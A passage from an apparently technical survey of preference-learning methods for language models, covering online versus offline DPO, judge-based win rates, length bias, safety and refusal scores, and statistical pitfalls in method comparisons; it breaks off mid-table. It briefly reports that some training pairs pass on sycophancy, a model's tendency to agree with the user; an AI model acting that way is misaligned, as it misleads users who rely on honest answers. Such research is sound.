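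Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of freshness in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained 770-million-parameter T5 models on four preference datasets, using IPO for all runs. An 11-billion-parameter model supplied the labels in place of human raters. Online training did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though the team tuned only the offline runs.

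They then saved every response from the online run with its reward-model label, shuffled them, and trained a new model on them offline, so that only the order of the data differed. The new model did little better than ordinary offline training on three datasets, but came close to the online result on Chatbot Arena. For those three datasets, neither a wider range of responses nor the reward model's labels can explain most of the gap between online and offline training. The remaining explanation is timing, because a pair is most useful when it reflects what the model is currently likely to write. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which fits the good results from semi-online training.

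Better responses alone did not help much either. When Tang and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint offline on pairs from the finished online model, which was much stronger, the checkpoint barely improved. Pairs written by models close to the checkpoint worked better. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' earlier finding that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. But here both responses in a pair came from the same strong model, so the difference between them may have been small as well as unfamiliar to the checkpoint.

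An example from Xu and colleagues shows how training on stale data can raise the probability of responses nobody has judged. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and A is preferred to B in the only comparison in the data. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once B's probability is zero, whether the freed probability goes to A or to the unjudged C. In a small artificial experiment, DPO raised the probability of one such unjudged response from 0.11 to 0.23. If C's probability rose during online training, the model would generate C more often and C would then be scored.

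### Whether the reward model adds something

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO, and that sampling from the language model adds no information about what people prefer. They prove that online and offline training produce the same model if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the best solution for each. Any advantage of online training must therefore come from a way in which real training departs from these assumptions.

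Their preferred explanation is that judging is often easier to learn than writing. For example, noticing that a summary has missed the main point takes less skill than writing a good summary. A reward model can therefore learn a fairly simple standard from a limited number of pairs, and reinforcement learning searches for a language model that meets it. With DPO, the language model has to learn to write well directly from the pairs. If this explanation is right, online training should help less on tasks where judging a response is about as hard as producing it.

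Swamy and colleagues report theoretical support for this account and experimental support from summarisation with Pythia models. They also report evidence against explanations that rely only on the benefits of fresh samples. Tang and colleagues' results support one part of the account. Their separate preference models classified 70–90% of training pairs correctly, while the offline language models, used as classifiers, peaked at about 70%. But among the offline runs, models that classified better did not tend to write better responses, and the shuffled data already contained the preference model's labels. The reward model may make fresh responses usable, while their timing determines how much the language model gains from them.

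The argument that sampling adds no information applies only when the scorer was trained on the original pairs. Test cases, mathematics checkers and new human labels provide information that those pairs lack. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, in its setting, a learner that keeps sampling from the starting model can face a far larger penalty for poor coverage than one whose samples improve as it trains. New labels also help keep the scorer accurate. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the preference model made more mistakes as the language model moved away from the responses the preference model had been trained on.

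*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that online training, even with good labels, can only work with what the model already produces. If the model never solves a problem, there is no correct attempt to reinforce. Xu and colleagues dealt with this in iterative DPO by using the benchmark's own solutions as chosen responses.

### The cost of generating responses

Extra computation is the least well-tested explanation. Tang and colleagues trained some offline runs for 20,000 steps, five times as long as the online run, without closing the gap, so more updates alone do not seem to be enough. However, they did not match total computation between the offline and online runs.

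*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared offline DPO with online DPO, which draws samples from the model as it improves, using equal numbers of scored samples. It tested models that predict protein structures, not language models. On one protein, the two methods did about equally well with 100 scored samples. With 1,000, online DPO reached a similarity score of 0.708, where 1 is a perfect match, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 regardless of the number of samples.

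None of the language model studies above gave offline DPO the same total computing time as online training. The extra time could be used for more prompts, more candidate responses per prompt or a wider search over settings, all of which can improve offline DPO. Li's online method beat DPO by 8.9 points on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters but had no advantage on MATH, and it also used extra generation.

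Semi-online training takes less time than fully online training and keeps most of the benefit. Because the generator stays the same between refreshes, it can produce responses for the next 10 or 100 updates in parallel while training continues. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and another 8 for generation in most of their runs. The time saved depends on the software and grows with the gap between refreshes, so the longest gap that keeps training stable is probably the best choice.

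## How the choice of outcome measure changes the result

Whether a recipe change counts as an improvement often depends on which scores a study reports. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on each of 14 datasets, the run on Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 ranked 13th by average score across six categories, but it would have ranked fourth without the safety category. In an example from an earlier section, the best learning rate for two Qwen3 models was ten times higher for static benchmarks than for chat. In another, the spread between algorithms was 19 points on GSM8K but half a point on MATH.

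### From verdicts to a win rate

Most judge benchmarks report a win rate, the average result over all prompts of comparing the model's answers with a baseline's. The benchmarks differ in the baseline, the judge and the form of the verdict, as Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, list:

| Benchmark | Baseline | Original judge | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | A single token, with its probability |
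| Arena-Hard v0.1 | An early GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | One of five verdicts |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | o3-mini, or Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | One of five verdicts |
| MT-Bench | None in its usual form | GPT-4 | A grade from 1 to 10 |

AlpacaEval 2 calculates the win rate by averaging the probabilities the judge assigns to the new model's answers being better. If the judge assigns 60% on every prompt, the win rate is 60%, whereas a benchmark that counted only final verdicts would record 100%. Arena-Hard has the judge compare each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), Arena-Hard's original instructions also ask the judge to write its own answer first and to consider qualities such as helpfulness, concision and creativity.

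JudgeArena is an open-source library that runs all of these benchmarks with any judge. It asks the judge to grade both answers from 0 to 10 and converts the grades, $s_A$ and $s_B$, into a probability that A wins:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(0.3\,(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Grades of 10 and 9 give a win probability of 0.57, and grades of 10 and 1 give 0.94. When Lushtaku and colleagues estimated Elo ratings from judged comparisons, using these probabilities instead of plain verdicts brought the ratings closer to those from human votes. The average error was still 54 Elo points per model.

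The baseline affects how large an improvement looks. Lushtaku and colleagues tested two versions of OLMo 3 7B with the same judge and the same grading method throughout:

| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 54% | 53% | 15% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 51% | 13% | 63% |
| Difference | 10 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Win rates change less when the baseline is much stronger than the model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an improvement that raises a win rate from 44% to 54% against one baseline would raise it from 13% to only about 18% against a stronger one. The actual rise on Arena-Hard v2.0 was even smaller, so the prompts probably matter too. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tested 22 models as baselines and recommends one of middling strength.

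### Length and style

Preference learning tends to make answers longer. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the chosen response in a pair is usually the longer one. The model can therefore learn to write more whether or not the extra text helps. In online training, a reward model can have the same effect, as it did in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments.

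People and language-model judges both tend to prefer longer answers. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, analysed nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same responses. A response one standard deviation longer was 11 percentage points more likely to win among users, 6 points with GPT-4o and 14 points with Llama 3 70B. These figures adjust for refusals and similarity to the prompt but not for quality, and some of the longer answers presumably won because they were more complete.

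AlpacaEval's length correction uses a logistic regression. For each model, Dubois and colleagues predict the judge's preference on prompt $x$ from

$$P(\text{model beats baseline}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \varphi \tanh\left(\frac{d}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $d$ is how much longer its answer is, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The fitted number $\varphi$ measures how strongly length goes with winning. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so an extremely long answer counts little more than a very long one. The last term adjusts for the prompt's difficulty, $\gamma_x$. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all prompts with the length term set to zero.

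If $\theta$ is −0.4, $\varphi$ is 0.8 and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the predicted chance of winning is 55%, ignoring difficulty. Setting the length term to zero reduces it to 40%, so the model goes from being ahead of the baseline to being behind it.

The regression cannot distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may underrate a model whose longer answers are better. It also does not adjust for headings, bullet points or a confident tone. Arena-Hard v2.0 corrects for markdown formatting as well as length. Even so, outputs with no useful content can score well on judge benchmarks if they exploit a weakness in the judging procedure.

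### Which model is the judge

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which five models judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems. Each comparison already had a vote from a user. The next table gives each judge's agreement with those votes as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The last column counts how many of the 36 pairs of systems the judge's overall ranking puts in the opposite order from the human ranking.

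| Judge | Kappa | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 |

Two inexpensive judges matched the voters better than the larger Claude models did. Their verdicts were not necessarily more accurate, because voters make mistakes and have their own preferences. When Lushtaku and colleagues labelled 200 comparisons by hand, they reached a kappa of only 0.2. They say their automatic judges did better, but their table lists kappa values from 0.08 to 0.17.

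Collecting more verdicts from the same judge does not remove its bias. Voters had a fairly clear preference on 23 pairs of systems, and on eight of these Opus could not reliably reproduce that preference with up to 100 verdicts. Adding a second judge helped only when the first was poor. Haiku and Flash-Lite each reached the same conclusion as the voters on 22 of the 23 pairs, and requiring them to agree changed nothing. Requiring Luna to agree with either of them removed most of Luna's errors but left only eight pairs with a conclusion.

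Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite also favoured their own companies' systems more than voters did. This bias could affect recipe comparisons, because the training responses often come from the judge's own model family.

No single judge is best on all datasets. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found a different judge in first place on each of three datasets, and newer releases of the MiniMax model were not reliably better than older ones. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), judges changed rank between benchmarks, and on a harder set of questions most were more likely to reverse their verdict when the responses swapped places.

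Mahadik and colleagues found near-perfect agreement between two judges for most model sizes, which is compatible with these results. Their judges ranked versions of one model trained with different DPO settings, and the answers from those versions probably differed less in style than answers from nine commercial systems. Agreement between judges also does not imply agreement with people. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve judges compared the same responses. Even when all twelve chose the same response, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

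### Scores that diverge during training

Ivison and colleagues extended one of their best PPO runs from one epoch to three. The AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising. IFEval peaked after about half an epoch and GSM8K after about one, and both then fell. MMLU hardly changed. A team that used only AlpacaEval 2 to decide when to stop would have trained at least six times as long as one that used only IFEval.

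Weakening the KL penalty had a similar effect. The AlpacaEval 2 score was highest at the lowest penalty shown, but the GSM8K score fell. Ivison and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between training and evaluation, because the reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences and AlpacaEval 2 also uses a GPT-4 model as its judge. Optimizing more strongly for the reward model therefore also moved the model towards the judge's preferences. Any recipe that uses UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels and is evaluated on AlpacaEval 2 has the same overlap.

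Selecting among existing responses can produce much of this effect without any further training. These are the SFT checkpoint's scores in the best-of-16 test described earlier, with the 13B UltraFeedback reward model choosing:

| Benchmark | Usual response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 5.0 | 20.5 |
| GSM8K | 46.0 | 60.5 |
| IFEval | 43.4 | 47.1 |
| XSTest (safety) | 85.3 | 84.6 |

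The AlpacaEval 2 score quadrupled, while the safety score barely moved.

Win rates can also diverge from what DPO trains directly. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Zephyr, Llama 2 Chat and other preference-trained models scored below 60% on common datasets. This is possible because DPO rewards a change relative to the reference model:

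$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)} + \Delta$$

Suppose the first term on the right is −12, so the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, and training raises $\Delta$ from 0 to 5. The implicit margin is now positive and the DPO loss has fallen, but the left side is −7, so the model is still far more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one.

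Response length also affects ranking accuracy, because a longer response has more tokens and usually a lower total probability. Zephyr's ranking accuracy on one dataset was 42% with total probabilities and 54% after dividing by length. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together early in training, then move in opposite directions once the model is far from the reference model. A team that stopped training when ranking accuracy peaked could therefore miss later gains in win rate.

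### Safety after training on Chatbot Arena votes

The Chatbot Arena runs show that a gain in chat quality can hide large losses on other measures. All the models below started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT checkpoint.

| Training | Instruction following | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 44.2 | 47.8 | 56.6 | 91.8 |
| DPO, 2023 votes | 50.8 | 50.2 | 58.5 | 67.3 |
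| PPO, 2023 votes | 49.7 | 49.2 | 55.8 | 79.4 |
| DPO, 2024 votes | 50.7 | 50.4 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| DPO, UltraFeedback | 52.8 | 50.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 |

DPO on the 2023 votes improved instruction following by 6.6 points and lowered safety by 24.5 points. With PPO on the same votes, the safety loss was about half as large. Training on UltraFeedback improved instruction following more and did not reduce safety, so a gain in instruction following does not have to come with a loss of safety.

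Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena volunteers generally prefer more toxic responses. Another possible cause is that users dislike refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied what appears to be the same 2024 release of votes. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons, lost 51% and tied the rest, while normal responses won 36%. The penalty for refusing was smaller when the prompt was clearly sensitive. Ivison and colleagues removed ties, so an ethical refusal left in their training data would have been the rejected response about 86% of the time.

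Pairs in which the rejected response is a refusal would make up only about 4% of the dataset, but they all train the model to refuse less. Removing them and training again would show how much of the fall in safety they cause.

Automatic judges are more lenient towards refusals. Pasch's later paper gives the number of wins per loss, which avoids the problem that users declare far more ties than judges do:

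| Type of response | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Ethical refusal | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Technical refusal | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

In a technical refusal, the model cites a limitation, such as having no access to current news. If a recipe made a model refuse more often on ethical grounds, its win rate would probably fall much further with users than with either judge.

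Measures of continued use can also penalise refusals. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) searched chat logs for nearly identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise enough estimates, a refusal lowered the chance that the user wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), users reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial answers.

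### What a safety score counts

The safety scores in the Tülu 2 experiments average two tests. ToxiGen measures how often the model writes toxic text about particular groups when a prompt invites it. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts, which the model should refuse, and 250 safe ones that merely look similar, which it should answer. If the model refuses $h$ of the unsafe prompts and $r$ prompts in total, its XSTest score is

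$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{r + 200}$$

Models with opposite faults can get the same score:

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too permissive | 140 of 200 | 0 of 250 | 82% |
| Too cautious | 200 of 200 | 86 of 250 | 82% |

A recipe that moved a model from one row to the other would appear to have no effect on safety. Reporting the two refusal rates separately would reveal the change.

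Tests with only harmful requests can also disagree about which recipe is safest. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the same 10,000 safety-related prompts, changing only the source of the responses or labels. They then gave each model 100 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer got a 5. A second measure checked for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a successful attack. These are the averages over the six models:

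| Chosen and rejected responses | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset's chosen response over the model's own | 57% | 86% |
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 54% | 77% |
| Larger model's response over the model's own | 55% | 85% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 74% |
| Best over worst from six models of similar size | 28% | 63% |
| Best over worst from 11 models | 22% | 36% |
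| Best over worst of the model's own | 14% | 54% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model becomes safest by training on its own responses. This was true of all six models when GPT-4o graded the answers, but under the keyword measure, training on responses from the pool of 11 models gave the lowest or joint lowest attack success rate on all six. GPT-4o's grades are probably closer to what matters, because an answer can be harmless without containing a stock refusal. One Mistral model trained on the human-labelled pairs had an attack success rate of 90% by keywords and 4% by GPT-4o's grades.

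The high attack rates in the first three rows are partly due to how those recipes labeled responses. They always marked the outside response as chosen, even if the model's own was safer. In the last three rows, a reward model picked the chosen response, so those rows compare sources more fairly. The difference between the model's own responses and the pool of 11 is much smaller there, at 8 points.

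When GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to recognise superficial differences between the two sources, an explanation similar to the one given earlier for the failed strong-against-weak experiments. They could not identify the feature responsible. On Llama 2 7B, equalising the average length of the original dataset's responses and the model's own reduced attack success only from 51% to 49%, and removing formatting marks raised it to 60%.

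Wang and colleagues also trained models on general prompts from UltraFeedback, using most of the same response sources. Averages over five general benchmarks differed by at most 2 points for any model. But they ran the safety tests on different models, so the experiment does not show that a single training run can change safety without affecting general ability. Some individual benchmark scores also changed more than the averages. On one Mistral model, using GPT-4o's responses instead of the original pairs lowered MMLU from 47 to 37 and raised TruthfulQA from 39 to 50.

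### Truthfulness, agreement and variety

Safety scores predict truthfulness poorly. In Wang and colleagues' general experiments, all six models scored higher on TruthfulQA, by 6 points on average, when trained to prefer GPT-4o's responses than when trained only on their own. In the safety experiments, which used different prompts, training only on the model's own responses worked better. Of two other 13-billion-parameter models that Ivison and colleagues tested, Nous Hermes scored 80.5 for truthfulness and 43.9 for safety, while Vicuna 1.5 scored 62.8 and 92.4.

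TruthfulQA measures only part of honesty, because it does not test whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. None of the eight main benchmarks directly measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In the 2026 study mentioned earlier, strong-against-weak pairs passed this tendency on to the trained model.

Preference learning can also make a model's answers less varied. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give two good answers, and the reward model scores one just 0.1 higher. Under the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, the odds in favour of that answer become

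$$e^{0.1/\beta}$$

This ratio is 2.7 to 1 at a beta of 0.1 and about 22,000 to 1 at a beta of 0.01. Real training does not go that far, but it moves in the same direction. A judge given one answer per prompt would record a slight improvement and miss the loss of variety.

Variety in a model's answers affects scores that allow several attempts. In Ivison and colleagues' coding tests, a model gets credit for a problem if any of ten attempts works. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem on any attempt would score 89% on average. A model that always solves the same 30% of problems and never solves the rest would score 30%, even though it does better on a single attempt. The fall in the coding score from 45.1 to 37.7 after DPO on the 2024 Arena votes could therefore reflect worse code, less varied code or both.

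### Claims that a recipe is better aligned

"Better aligned" can mean that users prefer a model, that it follows instructions more closely, or that it refuses dangerous requests. The Tülu 2 model trained with DPO on the 2023 Arena votes followed instructions better than the SFT checkpoint but did much worse on safety. Whether it is better aligned overall depends on how much each change matters for the way people will use it. The case for calling the UltraFeedback model better aligned is stronger, because it improved on instruction following and truthfulness without lowering safety, though its separate rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal could still have changed.

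## Comparing published methods fairly

When a paper reports that a new method beats DPO by three points, the lead may come from the method or from a weak DPO run. Published DPO scores vary a lot even for the same model. The table below gives length-controlled win rates for Mistral 7B Instruct from three 2026 papers, two of which came up earlier. The third, *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), proposes HyPO, a variant of DPO that ignores the reference model on pairs where that model favours the rejected response.

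| Team | DPO | SimPO | New method | Lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 20.3 | 30.2 | 33.2 (ξ-DPO) | 12.9 |
| Liao and colleagues | 26.8 | 32.1 | 38.1 (RMiPO) | 11.3 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 35.1 | 38.4 | 38.9 (HyPO) | 3.8 |

The DPO scores differ by almost 15 points, and plain DPO in the last row scored higher than the new method in the first. Both of those papers used preference data from SimPO's developers and a version of GPT-4 Turbo as judge, so the gap probably comes from the training settings or from how the models generated their answers. The baselines agree closely on Llama 3 8B Instruct, where the same three papers report DPO scores between 40.2 and 40.9.

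Several things besides a better method can produce a lead:

| Cause | How it produces a lead | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal tuning | The team searches for good settings for its own method and runs DPO at default ones | Search equally hard for both |
| Different training conditions | The methods start from different checkpoints or train on different pairs | Retrain both from one checkpoint on the same pairs |
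| A judge that resembles the labeller | Training moves the model towards the judge's tastes | Add a judge from another model family and a test without a judge |
| Few training runs | One run of the new method happens to go well | Repeat both methods with new random seeds |
| Many comparisons | The team tests many versions and reports the winner | Choose on separate prompts and correct for the number of tests |

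When the judge resembles the labeller, the method that fits the labels more closely benefits more from that resemblance, even if both methods train on the same labels.

### What to expect from a limited search

Papers often compare the best run of a new method, found in a wide search, with a baseline at fixed settings. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) object that this comparison is little help to someone who can do only a few runs. They ask which method is likely to do well for a given tuning budget.

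They trained Phi-3 Medium, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, on pairs from a safety dataset called SafeRLHF and tested it on prompts from HH-RLHF, so the test prompts came from a different source. An OpenAssistant reward model scored the answers. The team compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, the length-normalised form of DPO that the Allen Institute also uses, and ran each over a grid of settings:

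| Method | Beta | Target margin | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.01 to 0.5 | – | 5 |
| LN-DPO | 1 to 3.5 | – | 6 |
| SimPO | 1 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1.6 | 24 |

The search also covered several learning rates and one or three epochs. The three methods performed similarly at their best settings. The paper gives most results as percentage changes from DPO, and the next table converts these to ordinary scores.

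| Best run | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the SFT checkpoint | 60.7% | 62.0% | 63.7% |
| Wins against the dataset's chosen response | 77.1% | 77.7% | 79.5% |
| Average length in tokens | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| KL divergence from the SFT checkpoint | 55 | 41 | 44 |

SimPO's best run beat DPO's in 51.1% of direct comparisons and lost in 47.5%. The methods differed more at less favourable settings. DPO's performance dropped sharply between its best run and its 75th-percentile run, while SimPO's and LN-DPO's dropped less. Many DPO runs never improved on the SFT checkpoint. Lower betas gave DPO higher but more variable scores, and 0.05 was the best compromise. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend starting with SimPO, at a beta of 1 or 1.5 and a target margin of about 1.2. They recommend LN-DPO when staying close to the starting model matters more.

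This is better evidence for someone with a small budget than a comparison of best runs, and it uses enough runs per method that one lucky run matters little. But the result depends on the grid. DPO's betas span a factor of 50 and SimPO's a factor of 2.5. Leaving out DPO's betas of 0.3 and 0.5, which did worse, would have raised its average. The team sensibly widened each range until scores levelled off or became very unstable, but someone who already knows roughly where DPO works well would have a better chance of a good result than the grid suggests. SimPO was also tested with nearly five times as many combinations of settings as DPO, which gave it more chances at a high best score.

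A team with a full set of trial runs can calculate what a smaller search would have found. Sort the $n$ scores from lowest, $s_1$, to highest, $s_n$. If someone tries $k$ settings at random, with repeats allowed, the expected best score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{n}\right)^k - \left(\frac{i-1}{n}\right)^k\right]$$

Suppose method A scores 60 at one setting in ten and 50 at the rest, while method B scores 56 everywhere. A's expected best score is 51 after one trial, 56.1 after nine, when it first passes B, and 58.8 after twenty. A paper that reports only the best scores would rank A four points above B, even though B is the better choice for anyone who can run fewer than nine trials.

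### Identical settings or equal tuning

One way to compare methods fairly is to give them all the same settings. This works well when the methods differ only slightly and each setting means the same thing in all of them. Yuan and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 8B checkpoint with DPO and with the simplest form of HyPO, using a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and a beta of 0.01 for both. HyPO won 55.9% of their direct comparisons, and training took about the same time. Because the methods differed only in how they treated the reference model, this experiment isolates the new idea better than the paper's headline results do, although it includes only one run of each method at one setting.

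Using the same value for every method misleads when a setting has a different effect in each loss, as with the beta of 0.1 that Li used for both DPO and SimPO. A shared learning rate can also mislead. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral with SimPER, which has no beta or margin, using the learning rate and other settings from their own method. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.3, and they concluded that training without a margin performs poorly. Liao and colleagues report 37.8 for SimPER on Mistral 7B Instruct, close to the score of their own method. The two papers' DPO scores also differ, so the learning rate may not fully explain the gap, but the lower score is only weak evidence against SimPER.

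The other standard gives each method the same tuning effort. It is better for deciding which method to use, but "the same effort" is hard to define:

- Four trial runs may cover DPO's one extra setting quite well and SimPO's two rather badly.
- The ranges matter as much as the number of runs. A search that misses a method's good region will underrate it however many runs it includes.
- DPO's usual settings already reflect years of other people's tuning, especially on UltraFeedback. A new method with the same number of runs has no such history, which can bias the comparison in DPO's favour.
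- Equal numbers of runs can hide unequal computation.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) illustrates the last problem. Its method sets a larger target for pairs with a strong human preference and scales the loss by a number learned for each prompt. To learn that number, the team first trains five auxiliary models, each on four-fifths of the prompts. If each auxiliary run made as many passes over its data as the final run, the five would together use as much computation as four more full runs. A DPO user could use that computation to try four more settings. The team acknowledges that its equal budgets cover only the final stage.

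### Noise from the questions and from training

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. If a model solves half of them, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{1319}} = 0.014$$

or about 1.4 points. For two models with independent errors, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, so a three-point lead is only about one and a half standard errors.

Testing two models on the same problems gives a more precise comparison, because only the problems that exactly one of them solves affect the difference. If those problems make up a share $d$ of the $n$ problems and the lead is small, the standard error of the difference is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$. When $d$ is 20%, the standard error is 1.2 points, and the same lead is about two and a half standard errors. Readers can do this calculation only if the paper reports results for each problem, or at least the number of problems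 that exactly one model solves.

This error describes two finished models. A claim about a method must also account for variation between training runs, which usually comes from the random seed, a number that fixes choices such as the order of the data. For DPO scores on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Li reports a standard deviation of 0.61 points across three runs in the main experiment and 2.27 points across five runs in the comparison of 20 losses.

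The two standard deviations are less contradictory than they look, because estimates from so few runs are very rough. Assuming normally distributed scores, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.4 to 4.7 points for the three runs and from 1.4 to 6.5 for the five. The smaller value is also slightly too low, because its calculation divides by the number of runs instead of by one less, the usual correction for a small sample. The corrected value is 0.75.

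If the true standard deviation across training runs is 2.27 points for both methods, the difference between one run of each has a standard error of 3.2 points from training alone. Five runs of each reduce it to 1.4 points, so a three-point lead is about two standard errors. More runs don't reduce the noise from the limited number of test problems, so a careful interval has to include both kinds of noise.

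### The best of twelve equal settings

Choosing settings by their test scores adds a bias on top of the noise. Suppose a team tries 12 configurations that are equally good and reports the one with the highest score. For normally distributed noise, the expected score of the winner is about 1.6 standard deviations above the true value:

| Configurations tried | Expected gain in standard deviations | Gain at a deviation of 0.61 | Gain at a deviation of 2.27 |
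|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.5 points | 1.9 points |
| 12 | 1.63 | 1.0 points | 3.7 points |
| 24 | 1.95 | 1.2 points | 4.4 points |

A team that did this for its own method and ran DPO once could therefore expect to lead by 3.7 points even if the two methods were equally good. The bias is smaller in a real search because some settings are clearly worse, so fewer have a chance of scoring highest. It is larger for a method with more variable results or a larger grid.

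The bias does not always favour the new method. Fan and colleagues list 24 combinations of beta and margin for SimPO, three betas for DPO and two settings for ξ-DPO. If they chose each method's settings by benchmark score, SimPO had the largest advantage from chance.

The remedy is to choose settings on one set of prompts and report results on another. Khorasani and colleagues used 500 prompts for tuning, 400 for comparing versions of their method, and another 800 to confirm the results. Their best version for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct won 68.0% of comparisons with DPO on the 400 prompts and 65.3% on the 800. Most of this fall probably came from the change of prompts rather than from selection bias, because two baselines also fell, SimPO from 61.0% to 58.9% and ODPO from 55.5% to 52.8%. The new method's lead over SimPO shrank only from 7.0 points to 6.4.

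Testing on fresh prompts cannot correct for a lucky training run, because the team tested the same trained models both times. Correcting for luck in training would require retraining with the chosen settings and new seeds.

### Nineteen comparisons with DPO

Testing many methods against one baseline raises the chance of a false discovery. A single test at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no real difference. For 19 independent tests, the chance of at least one is

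$$1 - 0.95^{19} = 0.62$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. In the comparison of 19 variants with DPO, the threshold became $0.05/19$, or about 0.0026.

ORPO's average was 4.1 points above DPO's, with a p-value of 0.013. If the two methods were equal, a difference at least this large would appear in about 1.3% of such experiments. That would count as significant if ORPO had been the only variant tested, but among 19 tests, at least one result this extreme is not very surprising, so ORPO's gain was not significant after the correction. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries instead of the chance of having any. When it is applied to Li's p-values, ORPO's gain is still not significant.

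Five runs per method are too few to reliably detect a difference of a few points. The paper states that they give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, or about 1 point. A standard power calculation puts that chance at about 20% without the correction and about 2% with it. If both methods vary as much as DPO did, a true difference would need to be almost 8 points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected test. The experiment could detect SimPO's 11.5-point deficit but would usually miss a gain of 3 or 4 points. The natural next step is to run ORPO against DPO again with new seeds, as a single comparison chosen in advance.

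### Seeds that changed nothing

All these calculations assume that repeated runs differ, but Li found that many of the runs in the study did not. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, a component called DistributedSampler sets the order of the training data. It has its own seed, which is zero by default, and Li's code did not pass the run's seed to it. Runs that differed only in seed therefore started from the same weights and saw the same data in the same order, and DPO scored exactly 51.18% on GSM8K with three different seeds.

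A standard deviation of zero can look like excellent reliability. After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each:

| Method | Score before the fix | Scores after the fix | New average |
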